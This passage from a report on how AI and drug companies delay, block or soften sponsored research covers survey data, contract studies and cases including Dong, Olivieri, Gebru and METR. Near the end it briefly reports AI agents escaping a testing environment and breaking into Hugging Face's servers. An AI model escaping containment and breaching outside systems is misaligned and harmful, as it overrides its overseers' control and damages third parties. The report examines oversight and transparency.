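Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter also titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, narrowing his request to a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

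The narrower request is harder for Anthropic to refuse. Its stated objection is that other developers would benefit, but the committee does not develop AI. METR's staff have already seen the material, so the company accepts that some outsiders can keep it secret. Anthropic could reply that every extra reader makes a leak more likely, and that it would be relying on the committee's rules for secrecy instead of a contract it had negotiated. It could also question whether MPs would learn much from raw technical evidence without expert help, although the committee could ask METR to explain it.

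If METR had lacked the right to disclose how much Anthropic had removed, the committee might never have asked. No reply from Anthropic had appeared by 5 December, the day after Byrne's second letter.

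## How often sponsors delay or block publication

METR's reports show how much a company removed in a few documented cases, but not how common such removals are. In medicine and the life sciences, disputes between drug companies and researchers such as Betty Dong and Nancy Olivieri drew attention to the problem, and other researchers have since surveyed scientists and read their contracts. Nobody appears to have done this for AI research on a comparable scale.

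The medical figures run from 1% to more than 90%, mainly because they measure different things. Suppose companies support 100 university projects. Ninety of the contracts let the company postpone a paper, and companies use that power in 15 projects. In eight projects the authors soften a conclusion before submitting, and in five others the paper never appears. A researcher could truthfully report the rate of interference as 90%, 15%, 8% or 5%. Even 5% could be too high, because authors may have dropped some of the five papers for their own reasons.

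### Delays that scientists report

The best-known survey is almost thirty years old. Blumenthal (1997), in the medical journal *JAMA*, surveyed 3,394 life scientists at the 50 US universities with the most funding from the National Institutes of Health, and 2,167 replied. Of those, 410 (about one in five) had delayed publishing results by more than six months at least once in the previous three years.

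That figure is a poor measure of suppression because it includes delays to apply for a patent, negotiate over one, settle an ownership dispute or protect the scientist's own lead over rivals. Only the remaining reason in the survey, slowing the spread of undesired results, resembles the suppression of a safety finding. *Industry-University Collaborations in Canada, Japan, the UK and USA* (Kneller, Mongeon and colleagues, 2014) reports that 28% of the scientists who had delayed publication gave this reason, which is about 115 people, or between 5% and 6% of the sample. Even this group includes scientists who delayed publishing their own unwelcome results without any pressure from a sponsor.

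Scientists with a company research partner were somewhat more likely to have delayed a paper (odds ratio 1.34). If 18% of scientists without a partner had done so, that ratio implies about 23% among otherwise similar scientists with one. For scientists commercialising university research, the odds ratio was 3.15, which would raise the same 18% to about 41%. A researcher's own stake in a product may therefore matter more than a sponsor's contract, although this kind of survey cannot show that either one caused the delays.

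Kneller and colleagues report that, in a second survey of US life scientists in 2006, 5% of those with industry funding had seen a paper delayed for more than six months to hold back undesired results, compared with 1% of those without. The relative gap is large, but the practice was uncommon in both groups.

Both surveys rely on self-reports, and scientists who gave in to a sponsor have a reason not to admit it. Both also miss delays shorter than six months. However, the surveys could also overstate the effect of industry funding, because scientists who receive it may work more often on subjects where a bad result can hurt a product.

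Academics who seek outside money may differ from those who do not. *Delay and Secrecy* (Czarnitzki, Grimpe and Toole, 2015) adjusted for this in data on individual German academics and still found strong evidence that industry sponsorship puts disclosure at risk. However, it covered restrictions on disclosure in general, not restrictions on unwelcome findings in particular.

Scientists also withhold results for reasons unrelated to sponsors. American Scientist's *Sharing in Science* describes a survey of geneticists in which roughly 30% had withheld unpublished results from other academics at least once in three years. Of those, 67% said protecting their own ability to publish was a very important reason, and 21% said the same of honouring agreements with industry sponsors.

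Kneller and colleagues analysed interviews with 90 companies about an important recent collaboration with a university. In Canada, the UK and the US, tensions over publication arose often in narrowly focused projects and rarely in exploratory ones. The companies chose which collaboration to describe, so the interviews cannot show how often these tensions arise overall. In AI, a test of one company's agent is highly focused, while a study of how neural networks learn is exploratory. If the same pattern holds there, an average across all sponsored research will understate the risk to safety findings.

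### What the contracts allow

Policies that let sponsors delay publication are nearly universal. The US General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor (now the Government Accountability Office), surveyed 171 institutions that carry out federally funded research. Its *Survey on Federally Funded Research at Institutions of Higher Education* reports that 92.4% let sponsors delay publication in some circumstances and 1.8% never did. Of the 160 that answered a further question, 94.4% allowed a delay so that the sponsor could look for proprietary information. The survey covered only policies, so it doesn't show how often sponsors delayed publication.

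Universities are much less willing to grant a veto. In 2004 Mello, Clarridge and Studdert asked 122 US medical schools what terms they would accept in clinical trial contracts, and 107 took part. *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) reports that about 85% said they would not let a sponsor revise a manuscript or decide whether to publish the results. The schools were describing their own standards, and might hold to them less firmly when a large trial was at stake.

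Trial protocols, the plans that an ethics committee has to approve before a trial starts, give a better idea of what the parties agreed. For *Constraints on publication rights in industry-initiated clinical trials* (2006), Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues read the protocols of 44 company-initiated trials that Danish committees approved in 1994 and 1995. In 22 of them the sponsor owned the data or had to approve the manuscript, and another 18 contained other constraints. The team found much the same in 44 protocols from 2004. *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted* (2021) covers 42 later Danish trials, whose documents the researchers obtained through freedom of information requests.

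| Approval date | Where | Protocols | Sponsor could constrain publication | Evidence of stronger control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994–95 | Denmark | 44 | 40 (91%) | Sponsor owned the data or had to approve the paper in 50% |
| 2000–03 | Switzerland, Germany, Canada | 456 that mentioned an agreement | 393 (86%) | Not separated from a right to review |
| 2004 | Denmark | 44 | 41 (93%) | Sponsor owned the data or had to approve the paper in 61% |
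| 2012–13 | Denmark | 42 | 30 (71%) | Researchers had to follow the sponsor's comments in 31% |

The blog post *Evidence About How Commercial Firms Control the Research They "Sponsor"* (2006) notes that the oldest Danish sample, 44 trials from 1994–95, included only trials that led to a publication. The sample is good evidence that sponsors held these powers, but it would have missed any trial that a sponsor used a veto to suppress completely, the most serious use of those powers.

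The row for 2000–03 comes from Kasenda and colleagues, who had the largest sample, with 647 protocols from six ethics committees, all with some company involvement. The 86% is a share of the 456 protocols that mentioned a publication agreement. The share of all 647 is 61%. Both figures combine protocols that let the company block a paper with those that only let it read and comment on one. The researchers had planned to count these separately but found the wording too ambiguous. With such wording, a clinician reading the protocol would not have known which power the company had.

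The drop to 71% in the latest Danish sample probably does not reflect progress, because that sample, unlike the earlier ones, included trials that a company only partly supported. Among the 32 trials that companies fully sponsored, 29 (91%) had explicit constraints, the same rate as in the mid-1990s.

Trials with partial industry support are the closest medical parallel to cofunded public research, and their terms restricted publication far less than those of industry-sponsored trials. In the Danish sample, hospitals or other non-commercial bodies led ten trials to which a company contributed drugs, devices, staff or money, and only one of the ten had explicit constraints on publication. Kasenda and colleagues found a similar difference. Among protocols that mentioned an agreement, the company could review or block papers in 383 of 417 industry-sponsored trials, but in only 10 of 39 investigator-sponsored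 trials.

This is encouraging for a university that takes a company's money for part of a project. But the numbers are small, and most of the investigator-sponsored protocols in the larger study (61 of 100) did not mention a publication agreement, which may have been absent or in another document. The parallel is also weaker if the company supplies something the researchers cannot get elsewhere, such as an experimental drug or an unreleased model.

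Protocols only summarise contracts, but Steele, Ruskin and colleagues (2019) obtained some of the contracts themselves for *Always read the small print*. The US non-profit U.S. Right to Know sent 129 freedom of information requests to public bodies in five countries about Coca-Cola's links with public health researchers. The 87,013 pages of replies included five research agreements with four universities.

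Under these agreements Coca-Cola could generally comment on papers, and researchers could reject the comments unless they concerned confidential information. One contract capped delays at 120 days. A contract with Louisiana State University required written approval from both parties for any paper that appeared before the final report, yet under the same article the company would not be approving the paper's content. Coca-Cola told the BMJ (2019) that it has no right to prevent publication of research it funds. That fits most of what Steele and colleagues found, though the approval clause in the Louisiana contract could reasonably have raised doubts for a researcher there.

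Steele and colleagues found no evidence in the emails that Coca-Cola had blocked an unfavourable paper. This evidence is weak either way, because it covers five contracts from one company and universities may lawfully remove documents from the files they release. One of the researchers also co-directs the group that requested the files. The most useful finding may be a negotiation at the University of Toronto, where Coca-Cola's draft contract gave it the right to approve or reject any communication that mentioned the company. The professor objected that this was very restrictive for an "unrestricted grant", and Coca-Cola agreed instead that the two sides would consult in good faith. A survey of signed contracts would have missed the stricter draft, and would not show which researchers had accepted such a draft without asking for changes.

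### Why the papers do not mention the restrictions

None of the articles from the 44 Danish trials of 1994–95 mentioned the publication constraints in their protocols. Kasenda and colleagues matched 268 protocols with the resulting papers, and 197 of those papers did not mention the publication agreement. In 25 papers, the authors' statements suggested they had been free to publish, but 18 of the matching protocols gave the company a right to review or block the paper.

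Some of those 18 statements may have been honest. If a company held a veto and never used it, an author could sincerely write that the sponsor had not interfered. In a trial with dozens of hospitals, the clinicians who signed the paper may not have read the veto clause. Journals ask mainly about funding and competing interests, and a declaration such as "Company X funded this study" is accurate under any publication clause.

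Authors also have a reason not to report a sponsor's veto. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors advises them to avoid agreements that limit when and where they can publish, and editors may refuse a paper if the sponsor controlled that decision. Reporting a veto may therefore lead to rejection, and editors will probably not ask about one that goes unreported. Kasenda and colleagues think some omissions may be deliberate.

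Outside researchers also have limited access to the contracts. The Danish ethics committees had not received the separate publication agreements for the 1994–95 trials, so Gøtzsche and colleagues could not read them. The researchers behind the 2012–13 sample had to sign confidentiality agreements to read trial documents and could not publish detailed examples. Steele and colleagues recommend that journals require authors to attach the funder's contract, which would show the sponsor's publication rights more reliably than another question on a disclosure form.

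### Papers that never appear

In the data from Kasenda and colleagues, trials with restrictive clauses were not clearly less likely to be published. They found journal articles for 60% of industry-sponsored trials and 60% of investigator-sponsored trials with some industry support. Among trials whose protocols had a readable agreement, 61% led to a paper when the company could review or block it, compared with 72% when it could not. The gap is in the expected direction, but the unconstrained group had only 39 trials, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

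The researchers did not ask the investigators whether a company had used its powers, so the 153 constrained trials without a paper remain unexplained. Companies may have suppressed a few of them, but most probably went unpublished for other reasons, since academic studies often go unpublished even when no company is in charge. *From registration to publication* tracked 168 trials registered by Dutch academic centres, and 39 of them (23%) had produced no journal article by October 2016.

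Research usually goes unpublished for mundane reasons. *Publication rates of research projects of an internal funding program*, a study of one German medical centre, summarises earlier work in which researchers mostly blamed a lack of time or thought the results unimportant, especially when they were negative. Attributing every unpublished study to sponsors would therefore greatly exaggerate how often they block publication.

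### Findings softened before publication

No study here directly measures the softening of findings. A researcher would need the early drafts, the company's comments and the final paper, and would then have to judge whether each change corrected an error or conceded to the company. METR stated that it sometimes left out unflattering claims, which authors seldom disclose.

Medical trials offer indirect evidence about who had the chance to shape a paper. *Ghost authorship in industry initiated randomised trials* reports that 33 of 44 trials (75%) had a ghost author, someone who qualified for authorship but was neither listed as an author nor acknowledged. In 31 of the trials the ghost authors were statisticians, and none of the protocols gave the clinicians a part in analysing the data. Clinicians in that position could write freely, but about an analysis that others had already shaped.

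A related problem is that few contracts guarantee access to the full data. Schulman and colleagues surveyed 108 US medical schools about their contracts for company-sponsored trials. At the median school, Duke Health reported, only 1% of agreements guaranteed authors in a multicentre study independent access to all of the data. Without that access, authors can hardly tell whether the company's summary is fair. Company employees also co-authored 260 of the 388 papers that Kasenda and colleagues found, and an employee who is a co-author can comment on a paper without a formal right to do so.

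This evidence shows that sponsors have the opportunity to influence publication. Some changes that companies request improve the paper, and a company statistician may well analyse a trial better than a busy surgeon.

### What exists for AI

Most comparable work on AI counts ties between researchers and companies. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* counted papers that acknowledged company funding, and Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, tracked papers on language technology with at least one author from industry. Neither study could show whether a company had delayed or blocked a paper, because both covered only published papers.

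*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined the disclosure of industry ties in a field where, as in AI, outside researchers depend on companies for data. It covered 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. Bak-Coleman and colleagues searched public records for authors who had received money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, worked there or collaborated with their staff within the period covered by each journal's disclosure rules.

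The researchers found such ties in 49% of the articles, but only 20% disclosed a tie anywhere in the text. Of the 227 articles that explicitly declared no competing interests, 42% had one. The real figures are probably higher, because when the researchers compared the public record with the CVs of the journals' academic editors, the record included only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

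The result may not apply to machine learning conferences, where company co-authorship is much more open. An undisclosed grant also does not mean that the company was involved in the paper. Bak-Coleman and colleagues add to the medical evidence by pointing to a possible effect on the choice of subject. Company ties were common in research on why users share misinformation and rare in research on how the platforms work. Companies may have steered researchers towards users' behaviour, or they may have funded people who already preferred to study it. Counts of delayed papers leave out findings that nobody looked for.

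Research on how companies handle AI flaws comes slightly closer to addressing contracts. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) compares AI vendors' public policies for people who report vulnerabilities. These policies apply to the general public, so they do not show what the same vendors put in signed agreements with universities. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) mentions that some AI researchers have been told to redact parts of their findings, but does not estimate how many.

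*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company whose algorithms screen job applicants by how they play online games. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers. The data use agreement, published as an appendix, does not let the company edit, restrict or veto the research, although the researchers accepted non-disclosure terms for its proprietary information.

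Pymetrics staff had earlier pooled applicants across all jobs and found no racial gap large enough to prompt scrutiny under US employment guidelines. The researchers instead analysed each position separately, in line with the guidelines, and found that 10.6% of positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants. This case shows that a company can share data nobody else has, give up control of the paper and see an embarrassing result published. It may not be typical, because a company willing to sign such terms may be less worried than most about what researchers will find. But readers of this paper know exactly what power the company had, unlike readers of the Danish trial reports.

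### How far the medical evidence applies

Some of the medical findings should carry over to AI. A paper that mentions no restriction is weak evidence that none existed, because in AI, as in medicine, disclosure forms ask about money rather than restrictions, and nobody attaches the contracts. The difference between full and partial sponsorship is also likely to hold for ordinary grants, since universities have more bargaining power when a company funds only part of the work. And AI researchers are surely no less likely than medical researchers to leave a dull result unpublished.

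The rates from medicine do not apply to AI research. Medical researchers can count missing papers because they have lists of the studies that began. The Dutch researchers started from a register of trials and looked for the articles, so they knew that 39 were missing. There is no general list of this kind for AI research. If a university tested 20 chatbots under contract and published 12 results, an outsider would see the 12 and have no reason to suspect that there were others. CAISI gave a fairly crude total for its own evaluations, but most AI testers provide less. Medical registers are also incomplete. Of the 1,401 trials that Danish committees approved in 2012 and early 2013, the later Danish team could not find 794 in the trial registers.

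Publication delays matter more for AI models than for drugs because developers replace models within months. The Dutch trials took a median of 30 months to reach print, but a drug usually stays on sale long after that. An AI model might go on sale in March and be replaced in September. If a team finds a serious flaw in early April and the sponsor holds the paper for 90 days, the hold covers half of the model's time on the market. Both surveys of life scientists would have missed this delay because they counted only delays of more than six months. A survey of AI researchers would need a threshold closer to 30 days.

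The reasons for secrecy also differ. Three of the five reasons for delay in the 1997 survey concerned patents or ownership. A patent delay usually ends when the university files the application, and the full result can then appear. AI companies worry more about trade secrets such as training methods and computing power, which are valuable only while they stay secret, so a patent filing does not end a company's interest in withholding them. AI research is therefore likely to have fewer patent delays and more permanent redactions, and a survey that asked only about delays would make the field look more open than it is.

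AI researchers have one advantage over medical researchers, which is that other teams can more easily repeat some of their tests. The later Danish trials had a median planned sample of 576 participants, and nearly all of them ran at several sites. Other researchers cannot quickly repeat a trial of that size, so a sponsor that suppresses one may suppress the only good evidence. If a sponsor suppresses a test of a public chatbot, another team can still find the same fault, as long as the developer does not suspend their accounts. No other team may have access to unreleased models or internal company records, so medicine is a better guide to those cases.

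Researchers could measure contract terms in AI without waiting for a register of studies. Public universities in many countries must answer freedom of information requests, so researchers could ask them for their agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other AI companies, as Steele and colleagues did for Coca-Cola. This method would mostly miss private universities such as Stanford and MIT. It would also be slow, since 129 requests about Coca-Cola produced five contracts.

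## How a company can hold back a finding without a veto

Most US universities refuse to let a sponsor veto a paper, but a company has other ways to delay a finding or keep it from the public. It can end the study, threaten to sue, withhold part of the data, influence which questions are studied, or refuse to let its employees put their names on the results. The best-documented examples come from drug research, where journal editors and inquiries later examined the correspondence. The AI examples are more recent and rely more on former employees.

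### What a veto did to a thyroid drug study

In 1987 the maker of Synthroid, the leading thyroid drug in the United States, asked Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), to compare it with three competing products. According to *Thyroid Storm*, an editorial in *JAMA* (Rennie, 1997), the contract she signed the following May made her data confidential and "not to be published or otherwise released without written consent" from the company. The university already prohibited such terms, but contracts like hers did not need central review until 1993, and Dong assumed the clause was routine.

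By the end of 1990 she had found that all four products were equivalent. Her team later calculated that switching patients from Synthroid to the alternatives might save $356 million a year. Boots, which had taken over the original manufacturer, spent the next four years attacking the study's methods and ethics. Two university investigations found only minor problems.

*JAMA* accepted the paper and scheduled it for 25 January 1995. Dong withdrew it twelve days before that date, after a university lawyer told her that, because of the clause, the university would not defend the authors if Boots sued. University lawyers had earlier reassured her that such contracts had never prevented publication.

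That July, company employees published Dong's data without acknowledging her team, in a reanalysis that reached the opposite conclusion. One of them was an associate editor of the journal that published it. The company stopped opposing publication of Dong's paper in November 1996, after an investigation by the *Wall Street Journal* and a letter from the US Food and Drug Administration, which concluded that the company had misbranded Synthroid. The paper appeared on 16 April 1997 with its content unchanged. If Dong's estimate was right and every patient would have switched, the 27-month delay cost about $800 million.

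The company's president said he had stopped a flawed study that would have endangered patients. The company later apologised for blocking the paper but continued to dispute its conclusions. Rennie accepted that products with equivalent averages might still affect an individual patient differently after a switch, but the company could have made that point in a published reply.

Rennie thinks the university could have asked a court to rule on the clause, and doubts that Boots would have sued if the university had supported its researchers. If he is right, fear of a lawsuit delayed Dong's paper as much as the contract did, and a company can create that fear with a weaker contract too.

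### Ending the study and threatening to sue

Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, was running two trials of deferiprone, a drug that removes the iron that builds up in people who need regular transfusions. The drug company Apotex supported both trials. A committee spent two years examining what happened next, and the Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT) published its report.

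A 1993 contract for one trial let Apotex control the release of data until a year after the trial ended, which University of Toronto policy allowed. The 1995 contract for the other trial had no confidentiality clause. Each contract let Apotex stop its trial at any time.

Early in 1996 Olivieri noticed that the drug was losing its effect in some patients. The hospital's research ethics board accepted that she had to warn the participants in both trials. Apotex disputed the risk. On 24 May, as she was preparing to tell the participants, the company ended both trials and warned her of legal consequences if she informed patients or anyone else.

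The evidence of this risk came from the trial whose contract had no confidentiality clause, so Apotex had little contractual basis for silencing Olivieri about it. The company's legal warnings still impeded her. Her lawyers were supplied by a doctors' mutual defence organisation, and their main job was to limit her own legal exposure. Neither the hospital nor the university gave her effective support until 1999.

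Olivieri reported results at a scientific meeting, although Apotex tried to stop her. In February 1997 she found signs that the drug might also damage the liver, and told her patients and the regulators despite further warnings. Her full paper appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in August 1998, more than two years after Apotex ended the trials.

Apotex maintained that this was a scientific disagreement. In 1998, a review set up by the hospital blamed Olivieri for failing to report the liver risk to the ethics board. The CAUT committee rejected that finding, saying she had no duty to report to the board because the trials had ended. CAUT represents academics, but its committee had documents from Olivieri's side that the hospital's reviewer had not seen.

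Public funding did not protect the findings. Canada's Medical Research Council matched Apotex's funding for the randomised trial, but it had no rule against the confidentiality clause and no safeguards for patients if the company ended the trial early.

A settlement can also add a restriction that the original contract lacked. When Olivieri and Apotex settled their defamation claims in November 2004, she promised not to "disparage" the company or the drug, according to CAUT Bulletin (2009). Four years later a judge ordered Apotex to comply with its side of the settlement, which included paying her $800,000.

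An AI company could close the researchers' accounts and end a study much faster than Apotex did. It could then fairly say that any paper rested on an incomplete evaluation.

### Keeping part of the data

James Kahn of UCSF led a multi-site trial of Remune, a treatment intended to strengthen the immune response of people with HIV, in 2,527 patients. He and his colleagues concluded that Remune did not slow the disease. According to Morton's *Company, Researchers Battle Over Data Access*, the sponsor, Immune Response, objected, arguing that the research agreement gave the UCSF researchers only the data from their own site and that the rest was confidential.

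The company also argued that nobody should publish until all the trial's investigators had reviewed and agreed on a manuscript, according to BioCentury's *Immune Response falls on arbitration news*. Such rules are reasonable for trials at several sites, but requiring everyone to agree lets any investigator hold up the paper, and a company that holds the combined data controls when the others can review the results.

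Immune Response began binding arbitration on 1 September 2000 to stop publication and sought $7 million to $10 million in damages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Immune Response Shares Fall 24%*. The paper appeared in *JAMA* on 1 November anyway, and the company's shares fell by about a quarter that day. UCSF, which had declined to defend Dong in 1995, publicised this paper itself and mentioned the attempt to block it in the announcement (UCSF, 2000).

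The university said Immune Response had withheld the final patient follow-up data from the researchers, and it filed a counterclaim for the complete set. BioCentury's *Immune Response, University of California infectious diseases news* reports that the company complained the researchers had left out signs of benefit in a subgroup of 250 patients. The researchers considered the company's analysis of that subgroup invalid. Readers could have judged the dispute better if both sides had worked from the same data.

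AI evaluators can be in a weaker position than Kahn if the tests run on the company's own systems. Suppose an outside team designs 1,000 tests of an AI agent, and the company runs them and reports that the agent behaved safely in 970. The team may be free to publish that figure, but without the transcripts it cannot tell whether the company counted crashed tests as safe, or what the agent did in the other 30.

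### Choosing the questions in a joint study

In 2020 Facebook (now Meta) began working with 17 outside academics to study how Facebook and Instagram affected people during the US presidential election. The academics had unusually good terms. They took no pay from the company and registered their plans before analysing the data. The lead academic authors had the final say over each paper, and Meta had no right to approve publication.

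The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. Three described experiments that changed what users saw, for example by showing the newest posts first. The changes made little difference to users' political attitudes over three months.

Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project as its independent rapporteur. In a *Science* article published alongside the papers, he called the studies rigorous and trustworthy but described the arrangement as "independence by permission" and said it should not be a model for later collaborations. He thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the academics' independence. They also relied on the company to tell them what data existed, and he saw no clear incentive for it to disclose everything.

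The academic team, led by Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, answers doubts about its independence by pointing to the terms of its work with Meta, which the papers set out. This is a strong defence of the results, because Meta could not drop an unwelcome result or change the analysis after seeing the results without departing from a public plan.

Registering a plan in advance is a weaker defence against Wagner's criticism, which concerns the questions the team never asked, because it does not help researchers who do not know that a more revealing dataset exists. A joint study of how well a company monitors its AI agents could have the same problem. The company might suggest testing four agents and not mention a fifth that its own staff worry about. The academics could then publish every result and still miss the most important finding.

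Meta could also affect the pace of the research without any right to delay it. Its own staff handled users' raw data for privacy reasons, so progress depended partly on how many people the company assigned. The first papers came out nearly three years after the election.

### When the company's employees are coauthors

A sponsored research agreement limits the company's control over the university's paper, but it does not usually change the company's rules for its own staff. Suppose a professor and two company engineers find that a safety filter misses 30% of dangerous requests in Swahili. The university's contract gives the company 30 days to review their draft but no veto. However, the engineers must submit the draft for internal approval, where managers, lawyers or communications staff may object.

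If the company refuses approval, the professor can wait, cut the passages it objects to, or publish without the engineers as coauthors. Publishing without them would leave out people who did the work, creating the kind of ghost authorship that medical journals try to prevent. She may also lose the use of the engineers' code and data, which probably belong to the company.

In late 2020, for example, Google asked Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of its Google employees. Her coauthors included Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, told staff that the authors had allowed one day for a review that needed two weeks and had ignored relevant research. Gebru left soon afterwards. She says Google fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation.

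"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" appeared in March 2021. Bender did not need Google's permission to publish, and the paper's argument did not depend on Google's internal data. A joint paper built on tests of an unreleased model would have been much harder to publish over the company's objection.

Internal rules have since become stricter at some companies. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic. One employee told the newspaper that the company had stopped research showing that its Gemini model was less capable or less safe than rivals. Google DeepMind replied that its policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the company said it did not block papers on security flaws and routinely published them after giving the affected developers time to fix the flaws.

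An academic who writes with DeepMind staff might therefore wait six months to publish under the embargo, although her university would refuse to sign a contract that let a sponsor delay a paper for that long. The university's contracts office might never hear about the embargo, because it is in the DeepMind coauthors' terms of employment.

OpenAI has faced similar complaints. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* summarises a 2025 WIRED report that the company had become "more guarded" about publishing negative findings from its economic research team, such as data on the jobs AI might replace. At least two employees reportedly left over this, including Tom Cunningham, who joined METR. According to WIRED, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should still discuss hard subjects but also had to build solutions,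 because it was the one putting AI into the world.

Kwon's argument is reasonable for a company to make about its own priorities. It is less reassuring for an outside coauthor, because governments can use a finding about job losses before anyone has a solution.

Former employees had made related complaints the year before. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's policy work on advanced AI, said the company had placed increasingly restrictive limits on what he could say in published research, according to Fortune (2024). Daniel Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research on AI risks, and said the communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. According to another Fortune article (2024), OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment on his account. These complaints are difficult to check because the unpublished drafts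 remain inside the company. But they come from several people who worked on different subjects, so a single personal grievance is an unlikely explanation.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Outside evaluators rely on employees to find records and explain what they mean. If a company dismisses those employees, even for a good reason, the next evaluation may be worse.

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Around the end of September, OpenAI dismissed the safety employees Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. Wang co-led a programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a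 system is safe.

OpenAI said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose the specific violations (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

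Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, but not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang says the company's reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was still writing its policies while the work went on. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring, and says he removed sensitive details before sharing material. Wang says the company had given her the email access for recruiting, that she had asked it to remove that access, and that she reported opening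 a sensitive message within minutes.

OpenAI may have found real breaches of its rules, and the employees may also have believed that they were following the practice of the time. An outsider cannot tell without the specific allegations. A company has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, especially when it is letting evaluators into its offices.

METR's report was already public, so the dismissals could affect only later work. The letter warned that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or narrowing what auditors could see.

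OpenAI did not end that work. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, on 16 November. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the terms fell short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman had promised in September, before the dismissals.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts staff from Apollo Research, one of the four assessors, the company must be involved before they have a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask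 to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

These limits may have nothing to do with the dismissals, but they give the company influence over a report before anyone writes it. An employee who knows about an unrecorded failure will probably hesitate to mention it if the company will know she did, particularly a few weeks after three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute over sensitive information. The assessors could then publish everything they learned, and the report would still omit the failure.

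### Losing the next grant or the next model

A company may influence a paper without doing anything if the researchers expect to need the company again. An evaluator who hopes for early access to the next model may soften their conclusions, as may a professor who hopes for another gift. If the company does retaliate, it can decline to renew the arrangement. Companies also cut budgets and change priorities for ordinary reasons, so a lost grant alone is weak evidence of retaliation.

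The drug disputes provide some rare evidence of this pressure. While Dong's paper was blocked, the American Thyroid Association narrowly voted against writing to the manufacturer to ask it to allow publication. Rennie reports that the association received more than 60% of its commercial sponsorship from that company. The members had not been able to read the paper, which was a fair reason for caution, and at the same meeting they voted to urge drug companies to remove publication restrictions from their contracts. Still, Rennie had the impression that dependence on the money had weakened the association.

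The University of Toronto had been discussing a donation from Apotex since 1991, and in 1998 the two agreed in principle on $20 million, with another $10 million for the university's teaching hospitals. After Olivieri's dispute became public, they suspended the talks until it was resolved. When the talks resumed, the university's president wrote to Canada's prime minister, at Apotex's request, to oppose a change in drug patent rules. He later apologised. CAUT can show why people suspected that the donation made the university slow to support Olivieri without proving that it did.

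The nearest equivalent in AI is METR's admission that it was slower to contest redactions because it needed good relations with companies. Few researchers will admit this, so other evidence would have to come from comparisons.

Suppose 40 outside groups have early access to a company's models, and ten of them publish a seriously critical finding. A year later, five of those ten have lost access, compared with six of the other 30. The difference, 50% against 20%, suggests punishment but doesn't prove it. With so few groups, a gap at least that large would appear about 8% of the time even if criticism made no difference. The critical groups might also have lost access because they were less careful with confidential information. And the comparison would miss groups that kept their access by softening their reports, because it would count them as uncritical.

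Early drafts, especially with the company's comments, would help identify those groups. Some drafts might become public through freedom of information requests or lawsuits. Researchers could survey evaluators anonymously about whether they had ever left out an accurate finding to protect a relationship, a more direct question than those about delay in the life-science surveys. A dated list of access requests and refusals would let outsiders see whether refusals tended to follow criticism.

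Evaluators may be unable to supply such a list themselves, because secrecy rules like METR's can cover even the fact that a group has no access.

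## Laws that limit what a contract can keep secret

Some laws protect people who disclose a company's secrets even if they signed a contract forbidding it. US law lets anyone confidentially give a trade secret to an official to report suspected lawbreaking. California also protects certain AI company employees who warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger. Neither law gives a researcher the right to publish what she knows. Newer rules in Illinois and the European Union require some assessments or publication, but in Illinois the company redacts the auditor's report before the public sees it.

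### Telling an official in confidence

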